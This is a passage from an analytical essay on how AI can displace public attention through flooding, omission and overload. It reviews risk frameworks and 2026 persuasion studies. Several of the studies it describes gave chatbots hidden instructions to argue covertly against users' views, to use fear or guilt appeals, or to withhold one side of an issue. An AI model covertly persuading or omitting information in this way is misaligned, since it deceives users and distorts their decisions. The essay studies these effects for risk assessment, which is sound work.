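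*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested a different kind of hidden instruction. The researchers built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 people, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used an unmodified chatbot, while the others used one instructed to argue against their position on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. The hidden instructions moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation.

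The researchers attribute the small effect to how rarely people had conversations into which basic income would fit. Omission doesn't require a change of subject, since a chatbot asked about local problems can just leave one out. But omission can't take much attention from a subject that the user would never have asked about, so a shortage of political conversations limits this tactic too.

Hidden omission would also be harder to expose than hidden argument. A user with a record of her conversations can show that the chatbot kept criticising basic income, but no single conversation proves that it was avoiding the subject of lead. Even if thousands of answers left lead out, the cause could be an operator's instructions, post-training or a poor web search. As with the Zhanggong emails, the clearest evidence would probably be internal, such as the instructions.

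## When lost attention counts as harm

If a leaked instruction proved that the town had told its chatbot to leave out the water tests, most residents would call that a harm. Many would hesitate to call the stadium letters a harm, although the letters kept the council just as ignorant. The argument's fourth premise is that a loss of attention is sometimes a harm and not just the result of ordinary competition. Whether that is true depends partly on what counts as a harm.

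### Three accounts of harm

On the simplest account, an event harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. The children in the clerk's town drank lead for longer because the nurse's letter arrived behind thousands of others, so those other letters harmed them. Other news also harmed, in this sense, the disaster victims who missed out on American relief because of it.

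This account works poorly when many people each contribute a little to a harm. If one resident had not sent her stadium letter, the clerk would have reached the nurse's letter a few minutes sooner, but the council would still have voted without it. No single letter made the children worse off, even though all 4,000 together did. If there had also been a campaign of the same size about parking, the nurse's letter would have been late without either one of the campaigns, so neither would count as having harmed anyone. This is a serious problem for assigning blame but a smaller one for risk assessment, because an assessor can compare a town that has AI writing tools with one that doesn't.

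The account is also too broad. If coverage of the stadium pushed a restaurant review out of the local paper and the owner lost customers as a result, the account would count the owner as harmed too.

*Harmful salience perspectives* (Whiteley, 2022) uses the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's narrower account, in which a harm is a setback to someone's interests. An interest is something a person has a stake in, and the interests that matter morally are fairly stable and reflect a deep-rooted concern. A parent's interest in a child's health qualifies, unlike a passing wish for more likes on a post. But the restaurant owner's livelihood also qualifies, so this account doesn't exclude ordinary competition either.

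Feinberg distinguishes harm in this sense from wronging someone, which means violating their rights. The stadium campaigners set back the children's interests without violating anyone's rights. Risk assessments also cover accidents, so they can count a harm that nobody is to blame for, but they still need a way to exclude cases like the restaurant.

A third possibility is that attention displacement damages a public good, something everyone in a society shares. Kapelner's *‘Flooding the zone’ and the politics of attention* applies this idea to a strategy that people often trace to a 2018 interview with Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. A government "floods the zone" when it issues so many orders and provocative statements that journalists and opponents can't keep up. Kapelner argues that this would be wrong even if every item were a legitimate policy proposal. A democratic public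 has to choose which problems to take up and how to solve them, and it can do neither without focused attention. On this view, lost attention can count as harm without proof that it led to a specific injury, such as a child drinking more lead.

*Digital Distraction and Environmental Deregulation* (2026) makes a similar argument about legal accountability. It considers environmental law especially vulnerable because the damage is slow, enforcement depends on monitoring, the chain of accountability can break, and the harm is unevenly distributed. A law can therefore stay in force but go unenforced because too few people follow a case for long enough.

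Kapelner says that flooding "destroys" the public's capacity for focused attention. The evidence on news coverage supports a weaker claim, since political coverage in the United States recovered about three days after a natural disaster. Flooding that lasts a week mostly occupies the public's attention, which matters if a decision is due that week. It damages the capacity for attention if people give up following public affairs. Kapelner writes that he had to "tune out" for a time, but his experience alone doesn't show how common that is or how long it lasts.

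### Salience without false beliefs

Philosophers have recently begun to ask whether a person's attention can be wrong even when all their beliefs are true. Whiteley imagines two newspaper articles that report the same cost and the same benefit of Brexit and differ only in whether the headline gives the cost or the benefit. Neither article contains an error, but readers will probably remember whichever was in the headline better.

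Whiteley argues that such patterns can be instrumentally harmful, by leading to harmful beliefs or actions. In an experiment by Susanne Bruckmüller and colleagues, people who explained how women lead differently from men endorsed more gender stereotypes than people who explained how men lead differently from women. Patterns of attention can also be harmful in themselves. Monika Korra, whom attackers kidnapped and raped while she was out running, has said she wants people to know her as a runner and not as a rape victim. According to Whiteley, thinking of her first as a victim disrespects her as a person, even if it has no further effects.

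The instrumental argument applies directly to attention displacement. The argument about disrespect is harder to apply because it concerns people who know all the relevant facts about someone and give the wrong ones prominence. The councillors didn't know about the lead, and they overlooked a water pipe rather than a person.

Disrespect is more relevant to people who are trying to speak. The philosophers Smith and Archer describe a working-class pupil, Shawn, who raises his hand while his teacher is answering middle-class pupils. The teacher doesn't notice, and Shawn puts his hand down. When this happens regularly to the same kinds of people, Smith and Archer call it an "epistemic attention deficit" and consider it unjust. The nurse would have had a similar complaint if the clerk had always opened letters from the expensive streets first. He actually read them in order of arrival, which treated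 everyone alike but delayed urgent letters.

Jessie Munton, a philosopher at Cambridge, connects salience with prejudice. Hear This Idea's *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines* discusses how the ordering of information might contribute to prejudice and what that could mean for search engines. For example, a search engine could answer a question about a town's immigrants with ten accurate reports of crimes. A user might form a prejudiced view of the immigrants without reading anything false.

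Watzl sets out the broadest framework in *The Ethics of Attention*. He thinks philosophers should study what people ought to attend to as carefully as they study what people ought to believe. He points out that the public already makes such judgements when it criticises spin doctors and troll factories for misdirecting attention. These critics are claiming that misdirection is wrong even if no one believes a lie.

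Watzl separates norms for judging attention by its results from norms for judging it in itself. Suppose a prejudiced manager notices mainly the weaknesses in some applicants' CVs and the strengths in others'. Judged by its results, her attention is bad because she will tend to miss the best candidate. It may also be irrational in itself because it rests on a prejudice, even if the best candidate happens to get the job. In another of Watzl's examples, a doctor glances at an X-ray, misses a lump and concludes that her patient is healthy. The patient is healthy, but arguably the doctor doesn't know it, because she didn't look properly.

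Fault and harm can therefore occur separately. If the clerk had thrown the nurse's letter away unread and she had turned out to be mistaken about the lead, he would have been at fault but no child would have been worse off. In the original story, he did his job conscientiously and the children still suffered. Risk assessment mainly concerns harm, but faults like the doctor's also matter because the next patient may not be healthy.

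### Who loses in each form

When a mayor announces a stadium to divert attention from tests that found lead in the water, the families who drink that water lose the most. Newspaper readers may enjoy the stadium story, but the mayor has used their attention for his own purposes, and voters have lost a chance to hold him to account.

Flooding also harms other people who use the same channel. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on its plan to revoke net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. Wu's *Is the First Amendment Obsolete?* recounts how somebody used bots to submit fake comments under the stolen identities of more than 100,000 people. The fake comments misrepresented those people and made genuine comments harder to find.

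Wu uses such cases to argue that American free-speech law protects against the wrong danger. Judges developed its main principles after the government prosecuted opponents of the First World War, and they assumed that few people would speak in public, that listeners had time to hear them, and that the main threat was government punishment. Now that speaking in public is easy, someone can silence a speaker by drowning her out, which Wu calls "reverse censorship". American constitutional law offers her little protection because courts usually treat the flood of speech as private action, which the First Amendment doesn't restrict, or as the government's own speech, which they have long assumed the amendment permits.

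Wu thinks flooding can be as effective as traditional censorship. His main evidence is research on China's 50-cent party, which documented the posts but not their effect on readers. His legal argument doesn't depend on how often flooding works, though, because even a speaker who could prove she had lost her audience to flooding would struggle to identify a right it had violated.

The audience has a stronger complaint when a selector leaves an issue out, because people rely on the selector to notice things for them. *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation* (2024) argues that current recommender systems tend to make it harder for people to attend to what matters morally. A parent who asks an assistant about local problems and hears nothing about lead belongs to both the audience and the group whose problem was ignored.

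An overloaded queue harms people whose items reach a reader too late and staff, such as curl's maintainers, who work longer hours to keep up. The public may lose little if somebody eventually reads everything. Across all four forms, the people whose problems go unnoticed have the clearest claim to harm, because their losses can be large and specific. A reader usually loses a few minutes, and damage to public deliberation is hard to demonstrate.

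### Objections to the category

Every article takes space that another could have had, so a category that included all displacement would be useless. Kapelner answers a similar objection by distinguishing ordinary distraction, which is common in politics, from flooding, which leaves the public unable to focus on anything. But he gives no threshold, and a new government that introduced its whole programme in its first month might fit his description of flooding. A more practical test is whether the lost attention affected a serious decision that was made before anyone could make up for the loss. Displacing the nurse's letter meets that test, but displacing the restaurant review doesn't, because the paper can print the review next week.

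A second difficulty is that no neutral ranking of important issues exists. Someone who cares more about jobs at the stadium than about a small amount of lead may not be making a factual mistake. Hardly anyone thinks an actor's divorce matters more than poisoned water, but agreement on such extreme cases won't settle whether lead or a dangerous road crossing deserves the front page. *Salience Principles for Democracy* (2022) instead uses the roles that journalism plays in a democracy to derive a principle for selecting news. People might agree more easily on those roles than on a list of issues, but they can disagree about the roles too.

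Audiences may also prefer the distraction, but their choice can rule out harm only when they are the ones who would suffer it. A critic who calls it harmful for millions of people to read about a divorce may only be objecting to their taste. But the disaster victims in India had no say in what Americans watched.

The objection is much stronger when displacement affects only the viewer. Whiteley considers a woman who wants people to notice her appearance before her personality, and concludes that whether this harms her depends on how far people can be wrong about their own well-being. One option is to ask what a person would want if she were fully informed. By that standard, a viewer has lost something she would have wanted if she skipped a report on lead pipes because she didn't know her own street had them.

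Browne and Watzl (2025), in *The attention market*, give another reason not to treat viewing figures as preferences. Companies in attention markets sell the ability to influence what people notice by changing what they see and hear. Browne and Watzl argue that this threatens people's autonomy and that the classical liberal defence of free markets doesn't extend to such markets. They have a good point about how people come to watch something, but it doesn't follow that viewers would rather have watched the news. Many people want half an hour of light entertainment after work and would still want it after careful reflection.

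Calling a rival cause a distraction can itself do damage, because it lets people avoid arguing that the cause is unimportant. People on one side of the dispute about existential risk have made that charge for years. In *We are All Future Distractions*, Daub criticises the idea that "disciplining the attention of others" is a form of political action. He doesn't object to people saying openly that one subject gets too much attention and another too little, which at least invites an argument about both.

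Governments could also use the category to justify censorship. In a reply to Wu for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the legal scholar Geoffrey Stone argued that flooding looks like a central problem only because American courts have been so successful at restraining government censorship, which he considers the primary evil. The magazine Reason, in *A Law Professor's Beef With a First Amendment 'Spinning Out of Control'*, accused Wu of using a later essay to push "sweeping rationales for censorship". The worry is reasonable because an official who could punish displacement could punish a protest march, which exists to take attention away from other things.

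But a government can recognise a harm without suppressing the speech that caused it. The clerk's town could hire a second clerk, postpone the vote or give nurses a way to mark a letter as urgent. Rebecca Tushnet, another legal scholar who replied to Wu for the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that American courts already consider displacement when a law requires a company to publish a warning. Judges ask how the warning will affect the company's other messages, so in these cases concern about displacement protects a speaker.

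The objection still applies to any remedy that removes content. It also applies to AI developers, because a company that trained its model to avoid distracting people would first have to decide which subjects were distractions.

### Four baselines

An assessor who wants to separate harmful losses from ordinary competition needs a standard for how much attention an issue should have received. If *A*\* is that amount, the part of the loss that counts is

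counted loss = min(*A*₀, *A*\*) − *A*₁,

or zero if the result is negative. Suppose an earthquake would have had seven minutes on the evening news, but a celebrity story cuts this to four. If it should have had ten minutes, all three lost minutes count, and the rest of the shortfall has some other cause. If it should have had five, only one lost minute counts. If it should have had four or fewer, none of the loss counts, even though *D* is still three minutes.

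There are at least four ways to set *A*\*. The table applies each to three cases: a singer's divorce that fills the news after an earthquake, a government office that posts cheerful messages under false names during protests over a factory explosion, and two weeks in which millions of people openly share AI-made videos of cats running a restaurant.

| Baseline | Divorce during an earthquake | Covert cheerful posts | AI cat videos |
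|---|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement of stakes | Harm if relief depends on attention | Harm if the explosion is serious enough | No verdict until someone identifies what lost attention |
| People's considered priorities | Harm if people wanted more earthquake news | Harm if people wanted to know about the explosion | Harm if viewers would rather have spent the time on something else |
| Agenda without covert or automated content | No harm | Harm if the posts displaced anything | Depends on whether openly shared AI videos count as automated |
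| Duty of a particular institution | Harm if a responsible institution neglected the earthquake | Harm if officials had a duty to inform the public | Usually no harm |

Experts can estimate how many people a disaster threatens, and they may recognise a danger that the public has never heard of. But using their judgement across many subjects requires someone to compare lives with jobs and freedoms, which in effect creates an official list of important issues.

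People's considered priorities are the issues they would want to follow if they had time to think about it. An assessor could find them with a survey, without needing officials to rank anything. But people can't prioritize a danger they don't know about. Residents who have never heard of lead in the pipes won't name it, although they would probably say they want to hear about any threat to their children's health. Questions about kinds of problems would therefore work better than questions about particular ones. Minorities would still lose out if the assessor averaged the answers, since a problem on one street is rarely a priority for the whole town.

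The third baseline removes the suspect content and treats the remaining attention as the standard, so *A*\* equals *A*₀ and the whole loss counts. An assessor can use it to judge the cheerful posts without deciding whether the explosion matters more than national pride. The judgment is justified because the posts deceive readers about who is speaking. Including all automated content would be a mistake, because the assessor would then count cat videos that people knowingly chose, and perhaps every stadium letter that a resident wrote with an AI tool. Restricting the baseline to covert content avoids this problem and still covers bots that pose as people, but it would not count the harm to the children in the clerk's town, where everyone wrote under their own name.

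A particular institution's duty does cover that case. The clerk's job was to pass urgent letters to the council, so the nurse's letter should have reached the councillors before they voted. The same reasoning changes who is responsible for neglecting an earthquake. A celebrity magazine owes the victims nothing, but a public broadcaster may owe its audience a warning or a report. A government relief office has to consider disasters whether or not they appear on television, so if it overlooks one because the news is covering a celebrity divorce, the office is more responsible than the editors.

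A baseline built on duties doesn't require an official list of society's most important issues, although each mandate is in effect a short list for one institution. Legislators or employers usually wrote the mandate before the dispute began, so it is harder to adjust to discredit a rival cause. A mandate can also be too narrow. If a government has never accepted a duty to tell the public about industrial accidents, its cheerful posts would escape criticism under this baseline, but not under the one that removes covert content.

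An assessor who wants to avoid ranking issues by importance could therefore begin with covert content and institutional duties. The cat videos would normally fall under neither, even if they drew more attention away from public affairs than every covert campaign that year. Anyone who counts that lost attention as a harm has to show either that viewers would, on reflection, have wanted something else, or that the videos harmed people who never chose them.

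## What current risk frameworks and misuse evaluations record

Cheerful posts under false names that bury news of a factory explosion can count as a harm on all four of those baselines, but a company assessing its model today might have no reason to mention such posts. The argument's fifth premise is that current assessments do not record attention displacement. Whether that is true depends on how companies and regulators define the risks and on what evaluators ask participants in their experiments.

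### The EU definition of harmful manipulation

The European Commission's Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess four risks: attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" that targets large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

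The word "or" in the definition matters for attention displacement, which usually leaves people's beliefs about the neglected issue unchanged. A definition that required a changed belief would exclude most of it. Suppose a government uses a model to write a million cheerful posts under invented names in the week after a factory explosion. Thousands of people who would have joined a protest never hear about it and stay at home, though they believe nothing false about the factory. The posts seem to meet every part of the definition, because the government planned them, aimed them at a large population, and used invented names to deceive.

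If the government posts the same million messages from its own accounts, the case is much weaker. Readers know who is speaking, and the messages aren't tailored to them. The messages count as persuasion only if the word covers any attempt to change what people do, as it does in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. An assessor who takes persuasion to mean argument would leave them out.

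The stadium letters don't meet the definition because it covers only "strategic" influence, and the 4,000 residents had their own opinions about a stadium but no strategy concerning lead. An assistant that leaves the water tests out of its answers is harder to classify. If the town told it to, the omission is strategic, and the definition gives special weight to influence that people "cannot reasonably detect". If post-training or a poor web search caused the omission, nobody planned it, but residents are just as uninformed.

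### Risks to democracy and society

Signatories must also look for risks beyond the four the Code specifies, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include risks to democratic processes and to freedom of expression and information. A council voting without hearing about poisoned water could plausibly count as damage to a democratic process. Attention is not among the examples, but the five types are broad enough that a company could add it.

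The EU AI Act's definition of a systemic risk then narrows the list. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely. Displacement by sheer volume is hard to fit under the capability requirement, since a model from 2023 could have written the stadium letters. A newer model might write better ones, but the clerk's backlog depends on how many arrive. A group of AI agents that detected a growing protest hashtag and filled it with posts from thousands of accounts would meet the requirement more easily, because older models could not have done that on their own.

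Other parts of the Code favour including displacement. Its list of possible sources of risk includes a model's scalability, its number of users and the vulnerability of the social environment around it. All three affect how much attention a flood or a widely shared omission would displace. The Code also endorses the precautionary principle for risks that scientists don't yet have enough data to assess fully. A company could therefore justify either assessing displacement or leaving it out.

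A signatory has less work to do if it leaves displacement out, because it must analyse and monitor every systemic risk it identifies. It has to do this work for the four named risks, but for any other risk only if its own analysis calls for it. The European Partnership for Democracy complains that "democratic processes" is too abstract to act on. That complaint is especially serious for displacement, because the listed examples include "false content", which would prompt a company to consider disinformation, but none that would prompt it to consider a true story that nobody saw.

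The Code applies to general-purpose models, not to the systems that companies build with them, although signatories are supposed to consider foreseeable features of those systems. Other EU laws complement the Code and may cover what it omits. A gap in the Code still matters for AI developers because the Code guides their assessments.

### Google's threshold

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) treats harmful manipulation as one of three kinds of misuse, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Google sets a threshold for each, called a critical capability level. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts "over the course of interactions with the model", and if additional harm on a severe scale can reasonably be expected.

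Read literally, Google's wording is stricter than the EU's because it requires a change in both beliefs and behaviour, while the EU's requires a change in only one. It therefore excludes a model that keeps people away from a protest without changing their beliefs. Google may not have intended this, since its own researchers count a change in either.

The phrase about interactions excludes more cases. The clerk never used a model, and neither did most readers of the government's cheerful posts. If people lose sight of an issue because AI-written content fills their feeds or inboxes, the threshold doesn't cover the loss, since it didn't happen while they were interacting with the model. A user whose assistant leaves out a subject is interacting with a model, so the threshold could cover a serious enough omission.

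The thresholds for the other two kinds of misuse instead depend on how much a model helps someone carry out an attack. A manipulation threshold of that kind could cover a propagandist who uses a model to flood a hashtag. Google also measures additional harm against a baseline without generative AI, which is close to comparing the clerk's town with one where nobody has AI writing tools. The framework therefore already contains the two ideas that a threshold for flooding would need, but it doesn't combine them for that purpose.

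Google describes its threshold for manipulation as exploratory and open to substantial change. The April version also introduced a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. That tier covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and the risk that a model undermines human control, but not manipulation, though Google may add other risks later.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework no longer covers persuasion, and its Frontier Governance Framework lists harmful manipulation without risk tiers.

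None of these frameworks has a category for attention displacement. The table shows how three versions of it fare under each text.

| Text | Covert flooding by a government | Assistant with orders to omit an issue | Unplanned overload, as with the stadium letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code: harmful manipulation | Arguably covered | Arguably covered | Outside |
| EU Code: wider list of risks | Arguably covered if it depends on advanced capabilities | Arguably covered if it depends on advanced capabilities | Arguably a risk to democratic processes, but hard to link to advanced capabilities |
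| Google: harmful manipulation | Outside, because readers don't interact with the model | Arguably covered if severe harm is likely | Outside |
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework | Arguably covered, but with no risk tiers | Arguably covered, but with no risk tiers | Outside |

### Tests that hold the subject fixed

A vague definition would matter less if the tests detected displacement anyway. Four large studies from 2026, with about 39,000 participants in total, show what evaluators of AI influence now measure. One study comes from a developer and the others from universities or government researchers.

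In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants first gave an opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, about a public policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side and, for half of this group, to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt.

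Participants then gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it. In the policy experiments, they could agree to sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a campaign group. The study's four main outcomes were whether a person's opinion became stronger, whether it reversed, whether they agreed to take a step such as signing, and whether they committed money. On policy, Gemini did better than the cards at changing opinions and getting people to agree to sign. Its results on supplements were weaker, and the cards did better in one comparison.

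Telling Gemini to manipulate people raised the share of its messages that contained a manipulative technique from 8.8% to 30.3%, but usually made it no more effective. Counting posts may therefore be a poor way to measure displacement, because the amount of suspicious content can be a poor guide to its effect. The eight techniques in the study also didn't include changing the subject or leaving something out.

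The background questions at the end covered participants' experience of AI and their attitudes to it, and some participants also got questions about money or health. None of these questions covered how important participants thought the issue was, what they remembered about it, or how they would otherwise have spent the time. Participants also rated the model on qualities such as knowledge and helpfulness.

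The researchers did not let participants leave the browser window, because the campaign groups were fictitious and participants might have looked them up. This was sensible for a persuasion experiment, but it also kept out anything that might have competed for participants' attention. One card shown to British participants argued that facial recognition diverts attention from causes of crime such as poverty. The researchers could measure from the outcomes whether people changed their minds about facial recognition, but not whether they thought more about poverty.

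*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models with political advertising. Its two experiments had 19,145 participants and covered two issues, a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour and whether immigrants without legal status should pay the lower fees that state colleges charge residents. In the first experiment, a conversation with a chatbot raised support for the lower fees by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a short video by a human advocate. Chatbots that argued against the higher minimum wage moved opinion by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an advertisement. The researchers estimated the advertisement's effect from an earlier study because their own video had failed to play.

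The second experiment tested newer models and had them argue against whatever each participant believed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion the most, by 18.7 points, and Grok 4 the least, by 11.8.

In both experiments, the main outcome was how strongly people agreed with the policy statement immediately afterwards, which does not measure issue salience. Someone who strongly supports a higher minimum wage before and after the conversation may go from never thinking about it to considering it the country's most important problem, and their answer on the agreement scale would not change. Chen and colleagues mention that someone could flood social media with AI-generated content, possibly with effects on a much larger scale, but they present this as another way to persuade people and leave it for later research.

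*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the study with the toughest human opponents, compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The researchers collected 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. On a 0-to-100 agreement scale, AI moved people 4.6 points further than the elite debaters did. Among participants contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

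AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered in less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The same speed would help someone fill a channel with irrelevant posts, though the experiments tested it only as a means of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that a rapid stream of claims could leave people "unable to determine what matters most". That worry is about salience, which their main outcomes, agreement and donations, don't measure.

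In the donation experiment, participants could keep a £1 bonus or give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence. The researchers note that donors may choose among many causes, but participants in this experiment could give to only one. The experiment therefore could not detect whether the extra money would otherwise have gone to another cause, such as a food bank.

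All three studies assigned each participant a topic, or a short list to choose from, and kept them on it. Hackenburg's team reports that the typical persuasive conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes. Evaluators do, then, sometimes record how long people spend on the topic being studied, but not how much time it takes away from other things.

### Eight weeks of conversation records

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* comes closest to measuring attention, because participants chose what to talk about with the chatbot. The researchers counted how often a version with hidden instructions argued about universal basic income. It argued the intended side in an average of 1.21 conversations per participant, compared with about 0.01 for the unmodified version.

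That comparison measures attention gained. The unmodified chatbot shows roughly how often such arguments would have come up anyway, so the difference is what the instructions added. The study doesn't report what, if anything, the added sentences replaced. The mentions of basic income may have made the answers a little longer or taken the place of something more useful. People with the altered chatbot sent about four fewer messages each over the eight weeks, but the margin of error was much larger than that.

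After five weeks, only a third of the people with the altered chatbot had seen it mention basic income. The researchers therefore added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic and financial topics on the home page. By the end of the experiment, the share had reached 60%. At the earlier pace, that would have taken another 11 weeks.

The researchers had to change what people talked about before the chatbot could deliver its argument to most of them. The digest and the suggested topics are a form of agenda-setting, and they appear to have worked quickly. Because everyone received these features, the experiment can only compare earlier weeks with later ones. It can't show whether the features drew conversations away from other subjects or made the economy seem more important.

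The conversation records could help answer part of that question. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, the war in Iran in 0.7%, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. These shares form a rough agenda for the platform, and changes in them would show which subjects gained or lost attention. The study uses the shares to explain why the chatbot had so few opportunities to persuade. It reports opinions about basic income, ratings of the chatbot, attitudes to AI and use of the platform, but not how important people considered basic income or what they remembered about it.

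An earlier test on the same platform came close to testing omission. In July 2026 the researchers gave the chatbot hidden instructions either to argue that social media benefits mental health and not volunteer any harms, or to cover both sides. They then paid participants to discuss the subject with it. People who used the one-sided chatbot became more favourable to social media by 0.17 standard deviations, and were less inclined to agree that scientists consider it harmful. Nine weeks after the instructions ended, the difference was 0.03 and no longer statistically significant.

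This shows that a chatbot that withholds one side can change beliefs for several weeks, but the same instruction also told the chatbot to argue, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the withholding. The chatbot also left out arguments within one issue rather than the issue itself. Telling a chatbot never to mention social media would test attention displacement more closely, though questions about social media's benefits might not detect any effect.

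The researchers recommend that future evaluations measure how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness, so it can matter more when someone tries to influence a large public. Following this advice would bring evaluations closer to recording attention, but a count of the persuasive messages that reach people would still leave out what they would have seen instead.

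### The case for the present scope

Google considers expensive security measures unjustified for manipulation, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself in other ways. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to most attention displacement.

This is a good reason not to treat displacement like a biological attack, but a weaker reason to leave it out of frameworks altogether, especially now that Google has a tier for significant harm below the severe level. How much harm displacement does also depends on what goes unnoticed, and the study of disaster relief shows that the harm can be large.

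Developers can also argue that displacement depends on who receives a model's output and isn't a property of the model itself. They can test a model many times before release, but not every inbox its output might reach. A thousand letters would be a serious problem for a town with one clerk, but not for a ministry with 50. The DeepMind researchers similarly explain that tests before release concentrate on a model's behaviour because evaluators can reliably observe it in advance.

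This objection is strong for flooding and overloaded queues. A laboratory test could show how cheaply a model produces 4,000 different letters, but not whether anyone would overlook the nurse's letter as a result. The objection is much weaker for assistants that leave things out. Researchers have measured which arguments and climate solutions models omit, using only the models, a set of questions and a way to classify the answers. Signatories to the EU Code also commit to monitoring their models after release, so their assessments don't have to depend on laboratory tests alone.

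Persuasion tests are also clearer than tests of attention displacement. If a person's agreement moves from 40 to 60, an evaluator can report the change without deciding which issues deserve attention. To report displacement, she must also estimate how much attention an issue would otherwise have received and explain why the loss mattered, and a company could dispute either judgment at length.

Persuasion tests measure changes in opinion more clearly than they measure harm. A change of opinion can be good for the person who changes it, and one of the largest effects in the Hackenburg experiments was an increase in donations to a children's charity. The DeepMind researchers used invented supplements and small bonuses because causing real harm in an experiment would be unethical. They also used a language model to identify manipulative techniques. It was about 95% accurate on clear examples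 but matched human judgements only 57% of the time on harder ones. Evaluators accept rough measures of manipulation because they consider the risk serious enough to study, so a rough measure of displacement would not be unusual.

The present scope also makes reassuring results easy to misread. Hidden instructions to argue about basic income moved support for a specific $1,500 monthly payment by an estimated 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero. This finding is useful for judging attempts to change an opinion by raising a subject, but it does not show what would happen if a widely used assistant stopped mentioning a subject, or if thousands of its users sent letters to the same office. A developer who overlooked this limit could wrongly conclude that hidden instructions have little political effect.

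Developers have good reasons to keep their current persuasion tests, because models can persuade people, with large effects under the right conditions. The objection to the tests' present scope is only to treating their results as an assessment of AI influence as a whole.

### Gaps in definitions and gaps in measurement

The fifth premise is largely correct. These frameworks have no category for attention displacement, and none of the four studies reports that content about one issue reduced attention to another. The premise is slightly too strong as a claim about the texts, though, because the EU Code could cover some cases.

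Covert flooding is harder to measure than to classify. An assessor can plausibly fit a government's fake posts into the EU definition, but has no established test of how much a model would help the government draw attention away from something. Google would also have to extend its threshold beyond conversations with the model to cover these posts.

Researchers can show that an AI assistant repeatedly leaves out the same points. But the EU definition of harmful manipulation covers these omissions only if someone planned them, and the assistant's answers alone can't establish that.

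Unplanned overload is the hardest case to fit into the current system. The stadium letters would not count as manipulation even if the clerk's backlog were measured perfectly. To cover them, the system would need a category for unintended harms, such as the Code's risks to democratic processes, and a reason to link the harm to the abilities of advanced models. One such reason is that these models make letters easier to write, but it is weaker because cheap older models do too.

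Changing the definitions alone would probably achieve little. OpenAI already lists harmful manipulation without tiers that would trigger particular safeguards, and a displacement category with no test could easily end up without them too. A good test could be useful even before the definitions change, because developers and outside researchers can run it without a framework requiring it.

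## How attention displacement could be measured in AI evaluations

The argument's sixth premise is that assessors can measure attention displacement well enough to assess it. For decades, communication researchers have recorded how much attention issues receive, usually for other purposes. The main difficulty is estimating how much attention an issue would have received without the competing content, which requires data from a comparison group or an earlier period.

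### What survey answers measure

The most-important-problem question has the longest record, but its answers reflect more than attention. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, suggests that people name the issue with the largest product of importance (how much they care about it) and severity (how bad the situation is). Suppose a resident gives lead an importance of 0.3 and a severity of 5, and the stadium an importance of 0.2 and a severity of 6. Lead scores 1.5 and the stadium 1.2, so she names lead. If the stadium dispute worsens and its severity rises to 8, the stadium scores 1.6 and she names that instead, even though she cares about lead as much as before and thinks it just as serious.

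Rewording the question hardly helps. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that people gave strikingly similar answers when asked about the most important "problem" and the most important "issue", and concluded that an effective measure of importance "remains elusive". People may also report what everyone else is talking about. Johns (2010), in *Measuring issue salience in British elections*, found that in 2005 people often named issues that were prominent in the campaign without knowing much about them. Someone who has just scrolled past 50 posts about a stadium might name it for the same reason. The Dutch survey of Google Assistant users asked separately about the most important issues in the country and in the news, so people could name an issue as prominent in the news without also naming it as important to the country.

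The question also doesn't show how people rank the issues they don't name. A resident who answers "the stadium" might put lead second or twelfth. Off and Trastulli, in *Who prioritises what?*, prefer surveys that ask people to give each issue a high, medium or low priority. But people can rate everything a high priority, and they are reluctant to give a low rating even to issues they care little about. Making people rank the issues prevents this, but then whenever one issue rises, another must fall, even if nobody has become less concerned about it.

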